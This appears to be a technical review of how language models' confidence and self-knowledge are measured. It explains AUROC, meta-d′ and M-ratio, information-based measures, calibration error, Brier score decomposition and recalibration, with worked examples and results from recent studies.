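In *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026) had MiniCPM-o 4.5 answer four sets of questions about sounds and images, then estimate the probability that each answer was right. These estimates had an AUROC of 0.698 when the sets were pooled and an average AUROC of 0.656 when each set was scored separately. They did better than the paper's own combined score in the pooled results, but slightly worse in the averages. The drop of 0.04 is modest, but each set still contained both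 easy and hard questions, so some of the 0.656 may also reflect difficulty.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a closer test in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, although they designed their method for a different purpose. Four models attempted multi-step tasks, such as fixing software or using apps, and stated their confidence at the end of each attempt. Before each attempt, the method also made a prediction by looking up how often the model had succeeded at similar tasks. The table averages the AUROCs over the four models.

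| Task set | Stated confidence after the attempt | Past success on similar tasks, before the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (using apps) | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.95 | 0.81 |

On AppWorld, the models' stated confidence predicted success less well than a record of past results that contained nothing about the current attempt. Stated confidence was clearly better than the record on SWE-bench Verified and slightly better on ScienceWorld, which suggests that it reflected some information from the attempt itself as well as the task's difficulty.

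The two highest figures for stated confidence come from ALFWorld and WebShop, where a model can do well by reading the result. A failed ALFWorld attempt usually ends because the model has run out of steps, so the record shows that it failed. WebShop displays the model's numerical score after the purchase, and this score remained in 30–60% of the stored records. Zhang and colleagues left both tasks out of their main comparison and recommend testing confidence only on tasks where failures are not visible.

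### What the twelve-model AUROC measures

Sun and colleagues' AUROC measures how well a model's self-audit ranks whole responses, although they write that the self-audit ranks "that model's own claims" moderately well. The AUROC is the chance that a response whose measured rate is above the model's median has a higher reported rate than one whose measured rate is below it.

A model could get a perfect score on this measure without identifying a single unsupported claim. If the judge finds five unsupported claims in one response and two in another, the model only has to flag a larger share of the claims in the first, even if all the claims it flags are supported. This is unlikely, but the measure can't rule it out because the model and the judge listed claims separately. GPT-5.5 listed an average of 33.8 claims per response and the judge listed 12.0, while Qwen3-8B listed 10.3 and the judge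 listed 14.1.

The AUROC also pools responses to all six writing tasks, whose measured rates ranged from 27% for birthday gifts to 58% for descriptions of the user's home. Many of the responses above a model's median were therefore probably descriptions of homes. A model could identify these as worse just by flagging more claims in any description of a home.

The paper doesn't report what share of each task's responses were above the median, so the following shares are invented to show how large the effect could be.

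| Task | Responses above the median (invented) |
|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 90% |
| Letter of recommendation | 70% |
| Main source of stress | 45% |
| Weekend itinerary | 45% |
| Dating profile | 25% |
| Birthday gift | 25% |

The shares average 50%, as they must when the tasks have equal numbers of responses. Now suppose that a score depends only on the name of the task, with the home description highest and the gift lowest. About 13% of the pairs compare two responses to the same task, and these are all ties. In the other 87%, the score ranks the worse response higher 79% of the time, counting ties as half. The overall AUROC is

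*0.13 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.79 ≈ 0.76*

Five of the twelve models had a lower AUROC than this, and the best was only 0.07 higher. With these invented shares, most of the reported signal could come from knowing which tasks models tend to guess on. If the real shares were closer to 50%, the task name would be less informative. The paper doesn't report AUROCs within individual tasks, so we can't tell how well a model distinguishes its better responses from its worse ones on the same task.

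Other features of the calculation probably make the AUROC too low. The judge found about 13 claims in a typical response, so changing one label moves the measured rate by about 8 percentage points and can push a response across the median. Differences between the two lists of claims add more noise. The calculation also omits some responses, most of all for Gemini-3.1-pro, where it includes 617 of 900. If the missing responses were unusually easy or hard to audit, its AUROC of 0.74 could be too high or too low.

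### What would a fair test report?

Researchers could get a better estimate from the existing data by splitting each model's responses at a separate median for each task, calculating an AUROC for each of the six tasks and averaging them. Each task has up to 150 responses per model. If the true AUROC were 0.7, the margin of error would be about ±0.08 for a single task and ±0.035 for the average of six. That should be precise enough to tell whether the better models do more than recognise the task. The results should appear next to the AUROC obtained from the task name alone, calculated from the real shares.

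The model and the judge would need to grade the same list of claims to show whether models can identify their unsupported ones. The judge could grade the claims the model extracted, or a third system could produce a list for both. An AUROC could then measure how well the model's grades separate supported from unsupported claims within each response. Comparing claims within a response would also control for the user and the task, since every claim in a response has the same three facts behind it. The four labels would produce many ties, so the model should also give each claim a numerical confidence, and the report should state how often the numbers tie.

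Even claims within one response differ in difficulty. "The user works as a software engineer" is easier to grade than a guess about the user's furniture, and a model might raise its score by flagging every claim about furniture. Generating many responses to the same request would let researchers compare claims about the same subject, as Zhou and colleagues compared answers to the same question. The number of supported and unsupported claims in each comparison also matters, because an AUROC can depend on a handful of errors even when the total number of claims is large.

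### Can a model judge its own errors better than another model can?

Another way to separate difficulty from self-knowledge is to ask a different model to predict the same errors. Any capable model can detect that a question is obscure or a calculation is long. If a model also has what researchers call privileged access, meaning private information about its own answers such as how easily it recalled a fact, it should predict its own errors better than an equally capable outside model does.

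*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested whether a model can predict its own correctness better than another model can predict it. The tests covered five model families and sizes from 3 to 72 billion parameters. Models showed no consistent advantage in predicting their own correctness, with or without extra training for the task.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, suggest that this kind of test can miss an advantage. In their experiments, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a second model can predict the first one's errors quite well from information about its own errors.

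Researchers trained probes to predict from a model's internal activations, before it answered, whether its answer would be right. They trained other probes to predict the same outcomes from a different model's activations on the same questions. Over all questions, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage. When the researchers included only questions where one model was right and the other wrong, the model's own activations gave slightly better predictions on factual questions. In a version with four models, the AUROC improved by 0.015 to 0.034 on two of the three factual datasets, and less consistently on the third. There was no improvement on mathematics problems.

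This difference makes sense if the private information concerns memory. Two models may have learned different facts, but much the same steps make a mathematics problem hard for both. In the factual tests, the advantage grew in the later layers of the network, which fits this explanation, although the experiment didn't test the cause directly. The probes read activations that the model may not be able to use when it reports its confidence, so the result is weaker evidence that a self-audit contains private information than that such information exists.

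Two other studies tested whether models have privileged access to their own behavior, and reached different conclusions. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were each trained to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own responses and, separately, the other model's. Both models predicted Qwen's responses equally well, and the same was true of Llama's. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used models' explanations of their answers to predict what they would do in related cases. A model's own explanations led to better predictions than explanations from other models, even stronger ones.

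The second study's advantage could partly come from reasoning available to the model but not to the outsider. However, the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce a separate reasoning trace, also showed an advantage. The studies may disagree because they tested different abilities. One trained models to make predictions, while the other asked them to explain a particular answer. Neither measured how well a model detects its own errors.

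The twelve-model experiment can't settle the question for self-audits, because each model graded only its own responses. A direct test would also have the models audit each other's responses, using the same lists of claims. Stronger models are probably better auditors in general, so the comparison would need to account for each model's skill at auditing others. If models then ranked their own claims no better than a similarly skilled model could, their AUROCs would reflect an ability to spot doubtful claims in anyone's writing.

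## How can self-knowledge be compared between models that differ in accuracy?

A model that gets more answers right tends to have a higher AUROC, even if it is no better at monitoring itself. This happens even when all the questions are equally hard, so it is a separate problem from pooling easy and hard questions. Psychologists correct for it by calculating how informative a person's confidence ratings could have been, given their performance on the task, and comparing the actual ratings with that limit. The correction suits questions with two possible answers, but researchers disagree about whether it also works for open-ended tasks, such as the writing tasks in the twelve-model experiment.

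### Why an easier task raises the AUROC

Suppose a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Its internal evidence about each review is a number that tends to be higher for positive reviews but also varies at random. The model answers "positive" when this number is above the midpoint between the average for positive reviews and the average for negative reviews, and its confidence is the number's distance from that midpoint. Such a model is an ideal observer, meaning its confidence uses all the evidence behind its answer.

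When the reviews are hard to classify, the evidence is often close to the midpoint. As Guggenmos (2022) explains in *Reverse engineering of metacognition*, many right answers are then lucky guesses, which get low confidence just as errors do. When the reviews are easy, the evidence behind most right answers is far from the midpoint, while most errors fall just on the wrong side of it. Confidence then separates right answers from wrong ones much better, even though the model rates itself in the same way.

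A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Take two positive reviews, and let *q* be the model's chance of getting each one wrong. The two pieces of evidence, measured from the midpoint, add up to less than zero with probability Φ(−d′/√2), where d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. This can happen in two ways. Either both answers are wrong, which has probability *q*², or one is right and one is wrong, and the wrong one has the higher confidence. One answer is right and the other wrong with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), so the chance that the right one has the higher confidence is

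*AUROC = 1 − [Φ(−d′/√2) − q²] / [2q(1 − q)], where q = Φ(−d′/2)*

| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC of an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

The monitoring is perfect in every row. A perfect monitor on a hard task can therefore have a lower AUROC (0.66) than a poor monitor on an easy task (0.75). Differences in task performance have also misled research on people. Guggenmos cites a meta-analysis of studies that had seemed to show poor metacognition in people with schizophrenia. The deficit appeared only in studies that did not control for task performance.

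The simplest solution is to compare only models with similar accuracy. *System Switch* (2026), which studies when a fast decision model should stop and think, compares five models that answered between 54% and 60% of a set of command questions correctly. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.60 to 0.89, and the two most accurate models had the two lowest. The paper draws no conclusions about differences within a family of models whose accuracy ranged from 29% to 60%. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) also found that sensitivity varied widely between language models and did not closely follow their accuracy.

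Matching models on accuracy excludes most pairs, and it works badly for very accurate models. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-nano both answered 94.4% of 108 diagnostic questions correctly and had AUROCs of 0.919 and 0.873, but each AUROC depends on only six wrong answers. GPT-5.5 made no errors, so its AUROC could not be calculated.

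### Separating the answer from the confidence

In a two-choice task, researchers can measure a model's ability from its answers, without its confidence ratings. They use the same formulas as for the observers of faint lights, *d′ = z(h) − z(f)* for ability and *c = −½ [z(h) + z(f)]* for the position of the decision threshold, or type-1 criterion. Here *h* is the share of positive reviews that the model calls positive, and *f* is the share of negative reviews that it calls positive. The relative criterion, *c′ = c/d′*, is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two averages, as a share of the distance between them.

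The type-1 criterion, *c*, describes how readily a model gives one answer rather than another, which is different from how strictly it grades its own answers. A model may be reluctant to call a review positive and still be certain of every answer it gives. Servajean and Servajean could shift *c* just by telling a model that one kind of mistake was riskier.

### How meta-d′ works

In 2012, Maniscalco and Lau introduced meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. Meta-d′ equals d′ if the model used all its evidence when rating its confidence, and is lower if some of that evidence was lost before the rating.

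Suppose the model classifies 1,000 reviews, half of them positive, and gets 420 of each kind right. Then *h* is 0.84 and *f* is 0.16, which gives d′ = 0.994 + 0.994 = 1.99 and *c* = 0. It also rates its confidence in each answer as high or low, with the same pattern for both answers:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 600 | 60 |
| Low confidence | 240 | 100 |
| Total | 840 | 160 |

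To find meta-d′, imagine a series of ideal observers with different values of d′. Each has its decision threshold at the model's own relative criterion, which here is the midpoint. Each also has an outer threshold on either side, beyond which its confidence is high. Place the outer thresholds so that every observer is highly confident in 37.5% of its wrong answers, as the model was (60 of 160). The observers then differ in how often they are highly confident when right:

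| | High confidence when wrong | High confidence when right |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer, d′ = 1.0 | 37.5% | 61% |
| Ideal observer, d′ = 1.5 | 37.5% | 71% |
| Ideal observer, d′ = 2.0 | 37.5% | 80% |
| The model | 37.5% | 71.4% |

The best match is a d′ of about 1.51, so that is the model's meta-d′. Dividing by the real d′ gives the metacognitive efficiency, or M-ratio:

*M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′ = 1.51 / 1.99 = 0.76*

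An ideal observer with the model's real d′ and the same 60 confident errors would have been highly confident in about 668 right answers, compared with the model's 600.

The percentages in the table come from two equations. Let *m* be the d′ of the imagined observer and *t* the position of its upper outer threshold, again measured from the midpoint. When the observer answers "positive", it is highly confident in

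*right answers: Φ(m/2 − t) / Φ(m/2 − c′m)*

*wrong answers: Φ(−m/2 − t) / Φ(−m/2 − c′m)*

Each denominator is the probability that the evidence led to the answer "positive". With *m* = 1.51, *c′* = 0 and *t* = 0.62, the equations give 0.714 and 0.375, as required.

The relative criterion has to stay fixed because otherwise a different d′ with a shifted decision threshold could produce the same ratings. "Negative" answers give another two equations, with their own outer threshold. There are then four equations for three unknowns, so real data rarely fit exactly and researchers look for the closest fit. Barrett and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. One minimises the squared errors of all four equations, and the other averages separate solutions for the two answers. They found that the two methods usually gave similar results.

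### When the ratio exceeds 1

An ideal observer has an M-ratio of exactly 1, which seems to be the maximum. Barrett and colleagues give an example of how a higher value can arise. Three observers have the same d′ of 0.91 but different patterns of confidence:

| High confidence when right | High confidence when wrong | meta-d′ | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.85 | 0.93 |
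| 70% | 35% | 1.54 | 1.69 |

The third observer's confidence contains more information than its answers. This can happen if more evidence arrives after the answer, for example when someone has to answer quickly but can take their time rating the answer. The same might happen with a language model that answers at once and then reasons before stating its confidence. A self-audit in a separate turn could also have this effect, since the model can reread what it wrote.

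An M-ratio can also differ slightly from 1 by chance. Ranjan, Makwana and colleagues (2026) give an example in *metasignal*, a software package for these measures. It uses 800 simulated trials from an ideal observer with a true d′ of 1.8 and a true M-ratio of 1. The estimated d′ was 1.93 and the estimated M-ratio was 0.955.

### Three models on three tasks

Servajean and Servajean calculated M-ratios for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. In separate tasks, the models judged a sentence's sentiment, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. Each model did 20,000 trials of the sentiment task and 10,000 of each of the others. The sentiment task needed more trials because the models made few errors on it, which makes meta-d′ hard to estimate.

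| Task | Model | d′ | meta-d′ | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
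| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All nine M-ratios were reliably below 1, so the ratings always left out some of the available information. GPT-5 and DeepSeek had about the same M-ratio on every task. Mistral's fell from 0.90 on sentiment to 0.69 on the missing word, so a good result on one task does not guarantee a good result on another.

DeepSeek's results show how much the choice of measure matters. Its AUROC fell from 0.80 on sentiment to 0.57 on the missing word, which suggests that its ratings had almost stopped distinguishing errors from correct answers. But its M-ratio hardly changed. The missing-word task was much harder for DeepSeek, which left less information for its ratings to use, and they used about the same share of it.

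AUROC and M-ratio ranked one pair of results in opposite orders. DeepSeek on the sentiment task had a higher AUROC than Mistral on the speech-or-writing task (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77), and both differences were statistically significant. However, Servajean and Servajean chose this pair to illustrate the problem, and it differs in both model and task. When they compared models on the same task, the two measures led to similar conclusions. The models had similar d′ on the first two tasks. On the third, GPT-5 had a far higher d′ than the others and also the highest M-ratio, though its lead in M-ratio was not conclusive.

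Tied ratings probably also contributed to the drop in AUROC on the last two tasks. The models used the full five-point scale only for sentiment, so ratings on the other tasks were tied more often, which pulls AUROC towards 0.5. Ties affect meta-d′ less because its fit accounts for where the thresholds between ratings lie.

### Does the M-ratio remove the effect of accuracy?

The most thorough test of these measures, *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025), used data from people. It compared 17 measures on six datasets from two-choice perceptual tasks, such as judging which of two squares contained more dots. To test the effect of accuracy, Rahnev compared each measure on easier and harder trials and reported the results as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A measure that fully corrected for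 accuracy would give zero.

| Measure | Effect of an easier task | Effect of higher average confidence | Test–retest reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 2.29 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| meta-d′ | 2.47 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| M-ratio (meta-d′ / d′) | −0.18 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Difference (meta-d′ − d′) | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Observed AUROC / expected AUROC | −0.39 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

An easier task raised the AUROC by much more than a Cohen's d of 0.8, which researchers usually call large. Meta-d′ was no better, and only dividing it by d′, which gives the M-ratio, removed most of the effect. The M-ratio slightly overcorrects, so the same person scores somewhat lower on an easier task. Subtracting d′ instead overcorrects more.

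Guggenmos describes a possible reason why the correction is imperfect. Rating one's confidence may add random noise, separate from the noise in the evidence. A fixed amount of extra noise would presumably degrade clean evidence more than noisy evidence, which would lower the M-ratio on easier tasks.

The M-ratio also depends slightly on metacognitive bias, which it is supposed to exclude. Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2021), in *Examining the robustness of the relationship between metacognitive efficiency and metacognitive bias*, tested this by converting people's four-point confidence ratings to a three-point scale in two ways, merging either the two lowest ratings or the two highest. Merging the two highest gives higher average confidence, but the answers, and therefore d′, are the same in both versions. It also gave a higher M-ratio in all three tasks, with effects of 0.14 to 0.31. If language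 models behave similarly, a model that states high confidence will look slightly more self-aware than one whose confidence is equally informative but lower.

The last column of the table shows how consistent the scores of 70 people were across days. A value of 1 would mean identical scores every day, and researchers often treat anything below 0.5 as poor. The M-ratio's value reached only 0.42, even with 400 trials a day. The AUROC's value was higher, possibly only because the AUROC partly measures accuracy, which was stable from day to day.

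This result matters less for language models, because a model's performance doesn't vary from day to day and researchers can give it thousands of trials. The margin of error on Servajean and Servajean's M-ratios was between about 0.03 and 0.12. But they warn that changing the prompt or the confidence scale might change the results, so repeating the experiment with different wording would test reliability better than repeating it with more trials.

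Rahnev concludes that no measure is perfect but the M-ratio is still a good default. Researchers should avoid tasks with a d′ below about 1, where dividing by a small number makes the ratio unstable, and should use a single difficulty level if they can. Mixing difficulties inflates the M-ratio, just as it inflates the AUROC, so Rahnev advises against assuming that a ratio above 1 is a sign of extra information.

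### Why open-ended answers are a problem

Most uses of language models don't limit the model to two possible answers. A model asked to name the capital of Australia can give any name, so there are no hit and false-alarm rates to calculate d′ from. Cacioli argues that the M-ratio is therefore undefined for such questions.

The first version of Cacioli's paper reported M-ratios by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two categories and the model's confidence as the evidence for them. Cacioli withdrew those figures in the second version. In a real two-choice task, d′ comes from the answers and meta-d′ from the confidence ratings, so comparing them is informative. Cacioli's earlier method derived both from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio was bound to be close to 1, however well the model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

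The withdrawn M-ratios differed between models because of the shape of the confidence scores rather than efficiency. The calculation assumes that confidence varies equally among right and wrong answers. When Cacioli measured the spread of confidence in each group, the ratio between the two spreads ranged from 0.78 to 1.18 across models, and its rank correlation with the withdrawn M-ratios was 0.95.

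*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* uses the type-2 version of d′, which can be calculated for open-ended questions but doesn't correct for accuracy. In a two-choice task, it also changes with the thresholds. Barrett and colleagues calculated values of 0.40 and 0.95 for the same ideal observer with two plausible sets of thresholds. This is less of a problem for open-ended questions, which have no decision threshold to distort the curves for right and wrong answers. Cacioli found that token probabilities for right and wrong answers fitted a pair of bell curves well, though with unequal widths.

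### An alternative from information theory

Cacioli replaces the M-ratio with a measure based on the work of Peter Dayan, which asks how much the model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right. If *a* is the model's accuracy, the uncertainty before seeing the confidence is the entropy of correctness, in bits:

*H(correct) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)*

The mutual information *I(correct; confidence)* is the average amount by which this uncertainty falls once the confidence is known. Dividing one by the other gives the share of the uncertainty that the confidence removes:

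*normalised information = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)*

The measure is 0 if confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 if it reveals exactly which answers are right. In the film-review example, the accuracy of 84% gives an entropy of 0.634 bits. The error rate is 9% for highly confident answers and 29% for the others. Knowing the confidence ratings therefore lowers the average uncertainty to 0.587 bits, a reduction of 0.047 bits, or about 7%. The same ratings had an M-ratio of 0.76, so the two scales are not comparable.

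The new measure doesn't require a choice between two options, so it works for any question with a right answer. But it doesn't correct for accuracy the way the M-ratio does. For the ideal observer described earlier, with a fine confidence scale, the normalised information is about 0.06 when d′ is 1, 0.19 when it is 2 and 0.32 when it is 3, while the M-ratio is 1 in all three cases. Dividing by the entropy adjusts for how often the model is right, but not for how much information it had about each answer. The result therefore behaves more like a measure of sensitivity than a measure of efficiency, which is what Cacioli calls it.

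### What Cacioli found

Cacioli tested four small open-weight models on 8,000 factual questions, from the collections TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each model answered every question at seven temperatures, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is, for a total of 224,000 answers. Confidence was the average log probability of the answer's tokens. These are the TriviaQA results at a temperature of 1.0 from the paper's third version, dated July 2026, which corrected the scoring of the answers:

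| Model | Accuracy | Normalised information | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 47.8% | 0.300 | 0.847 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 0.263 | 0.833 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56.0% | 0.206 | 0.792 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 62.7% | 0.151 | 0.760 |

The least accurate model had the most informative confidence, which removed twice as much of the uncertainty as the least informative, that of the most accurate model. This inverse relationship between accuracy and informativeness disappeared on Natural Questions, where their rank correlation was zero. All four models' confidence was least informative on science and technology.

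Normalised information ranked the models in the same order as the AUROC on both sets of questions, so for these models it added nothing to what the AUROC showed about their relative self-knowledge. Cacioli acknowledges that the AUROC would have supported the same conclusions.

Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 made the models less accurate, but for three of them the normalised information varied by no more than 0.027. This is some evidence that a model's accuracy can change without much change in how well its confidence tracks its errors. For Llama-3-8B-Base, however, the normalised information varied by 0.103, and its confidence became considerably more informative as its accuracy fell.

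Cacioli also calculated how much each model's accuracy would rise if it answered only the half of the questions on which it was most confident. The gain was 26.3 percentage points for Llama-3-8B-Base, 24.4 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 17.4 for Gemma. All four models ranked in the same order by gain as by normalised information. Two random rankings of four models would match 1 time in 24, but some agreement was likely here because both figures describe how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

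A less accurate model has more room to improve, so differences in accuracy still affect this comparison. Cacioli suggests they matter less here because each gain compares a model with itself. With perfect confidence scores, Llama-3-8B-Base would have gained 47.8 points and Llama-3-8B-Instruct 41.6. Base gained more points than Instruct but achieved a smaller share of its possible gain, 55% compared with 59%.

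### Can relabelling rescue the M-ratio?

Servajean and Servajean view meta-d′ more favorably for open-ended questions. They write that researchers can apply it by relabelling each answer as correct or incorrect. They accept that this may violate some of the method's assumptions and that other researchers avoid it for that reason, but they would use meta-d′ wherever it applies.

They don't give a procedure. If relabelling means what Cacioli first did, the ratio is close to 1 by construction, however much data is collected. Another procedure avoids this by calculating d′ from accuracy alone, as if each question had two equally likely answers. The formula is *d′ = 2z(a)*, which gives 1.99 for an accuracy of 84%, as in the film-review example. But a guess at an open-ended question is almost never right, so an accuracy of 50% can reflect a lot of knowledge, and the formula would treat it as chance.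 Llama-3-8B-Base, with an accuracy of 47.8%, would have a d′ of −0.11 and a meaningless M-ratio. Relabelling may be tolerable for questions that resemble a two-way choice, but Cacioli's objection seems right for free-form answers.

A safer option is to change the task to a choice between two alternatives. Liu and colleagues describe a way to do this with multiple-choice questions before comparing confidence with ability. For self-audits, researchers could show a model pairs of its own claims, one supported and one unsupported, and ask which is supported and how sure it is. This would give a proper d′ and meta-d′, but it would measure how well the model compares two claims, which may be easier than noticing a single unsupported claim in a long list.

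An M-ratio can't be calculated for the twelve-model experiment, but some of its models can be matched by how often they over-inferred. The judge found over-inference in 45.4% of DeepSeek-v4-pro's claims and 45.1% of GPT-4o-mini's, while their AUROCs were 0.78 and 0.65. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, the judge found rates of 38.5% and 37.6%, and their AUROCs were 0.80 and 0.61. These small differences in over-inference rates can't explain the gaps in AUROC.

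## Can a model be well calibrated and still not know which answers are wrong?

A model that is right 80% of the time and always gives 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. A second model, also right 80% of the time, is overconfident because it gives 99% confidence when it is right and 90% when it is wrong, yet a reader could use those two levels to pick out every wrong answer.

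| | Constant model | Overconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error (0 is best) | 0 | 0.188 |
| Brier score (0 is best) | 0.160 | 0.162 |
| AUROC (1 is best) | 0.5 | 1 |

The constant model is far better on calibration error and far worse on AUROC, and the Brier scores are almost equal.

### Expected calibration error

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. They take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. If bin *b* holds *n*<sub>b</sub> of the *N* answers, then

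*ECE = Σ (n*<sub>b</sub> */ N) × |accuracy*<sub>b</sub> *− confidence*<sub>b</sub>*|*

If each stated number has its own bin, the overconfident model's ECE is 0.8 × |1 − 0.99| + 0.2 × |0 − 0.90| = 0.188. If a single bin covers 90% to 100%, it holds all the model's answers. Their average confidence is 97.2% and their accuracy is 80%, so the ECE is 0.172. The score therefore depends partly on where the researcher sets the bin edges. It also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so many studies also report average confidence minus accuracy.

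### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, doesn't need bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence *c* and the outcome *z*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

*Brier = (1/N) Σ (c − z)²*

The constant model scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.160, and the overconfident model scores 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.162.

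In 1973 Allan Murphy split the score into parts that show why the two models tie. Group the answers by stated confidence. In a group with confidence *p* and accuracy *q*, the average squared error is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is the penalty for miscalibration, and the second would remain even if *p* equalled *q*. Averaged over all groups, the second term equals *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the overall accuracy, minus the variance of *q* between groups. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) derives this step from the law of total variance. If *w* is the share of answers in each group, the result is

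*Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty*

*reliability = Σ w(p − q)²*

*resolution = Σ w(q − a)²*

*uncertainty = a(1 − a)*

"Reliability" is a confusing name, because a higher value means worse calibration.

| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant model | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Overconfident model | 0.162 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.162 |

Uncertainty depends only on accuracy, so it is the same for both models. The reliability term captures the overconfident model's poor calibration, the resolution term captures its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, and these two terms almost exactly cancel.

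Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, but not whether higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that a classifier that always predicts the wrong class has the highest possible resolution. A model that gave 0% confidence to every right answer and 100% to every wrong one would have a resolution of 0.160 here and an AUROC of 0.

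Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found a milder version of this trade-off in real data. After recalibrating three measures of confidence, they compared them on the same 842 questions, using small Qwen2.5 models that got 28% of the questions right.

| Measure of confidence | ECE (10 bins) | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
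|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe of internal activations | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the lowest ECE but only half as much resolution as agreement among sampled answers. Most of the recalibrated values stayed close to the models' overall accuracy, like the constant model's. The differences in ECE are less reliable than those in resolution, since the probe's ECE rose from 0.034 to 0.050 with 15 bins instead of ten.

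Even the lower resolution may overstate how well stated confidence identifies errors. Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated each combination of model and question set separately, so the resulting values partly reflect how hard each set was for each model. This is mostly why the correlation between stated confidence and the probe rose from 0.09 to 0.83 after recalibration. Pooling can inflate resolution, just as it can inflate the AUROC.

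### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration replaces each stated confidence with a number that better matches how often such answers have been right. For the overconfident model, an observer could replace 99% with 100% and 90% with 0%. The ECE and the Brier score would both drop to 0, and the AUROC would stay at 1 because the ranking of the answers by confidence wouldn't change.

The constant model gives every answer the same confidence, 80%, so any rule that adjusts confidence using only that number must also give every answer the same new value. Changing the value from 80% makes calibration worse and still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. To find the errors, an observer would need other information, such as whether the model gives the same answer when asked again.

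Three methods are standard. Two of them first convert confidence to log odds, *logit(c) = ln[c / (1 − c)]*, and then use the function σ to convert the result back to a probability:

*temperature scaling: new confidence = σ(logit(c) / T)*

*Platt scaling: new confidence = σ(A × logit(c) + B)*

Isotonic regression instead fits a staircase that never goes down as confidence rises.

Temperature scaling can't repair the overconfident model because it leaves 50% at 50% whatever the value of *T*, so it can never move 90% below 50%. Platt scaling can do this because *B* shifts the whole scale. With *A* = 4 and *B* = −13.6, it turns 99% into 99.2% and 90% into 0.8%.

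Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive *A* keep the answers in the same order, so they don't change the AUROC. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) proves that an observer can also still select exactly the same groups of answers by setting a cut-off. Isotonic regression is an exception because its flat steps turn different ratings into ties. In Shen's tests, it reduced the average number of confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3.

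Shen tested eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Gemma3-1B got 25.5% of the science questions right, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.687. Temperature scaling reduced this to 0.262 and Platt scaling to 0.030. But its AUROC was 0.516, where 0.5 is chance, so after Platt scaling its confidence was well calibrated and still almost useless for finding errors. Gemma3-12B got 89.2% of the same questions right and had an ECE of 0.051 after Platt scaling, but its confidence was no better at finding errors, with an AUROC of 0.509. The highest AUROC in the study was 0.655.

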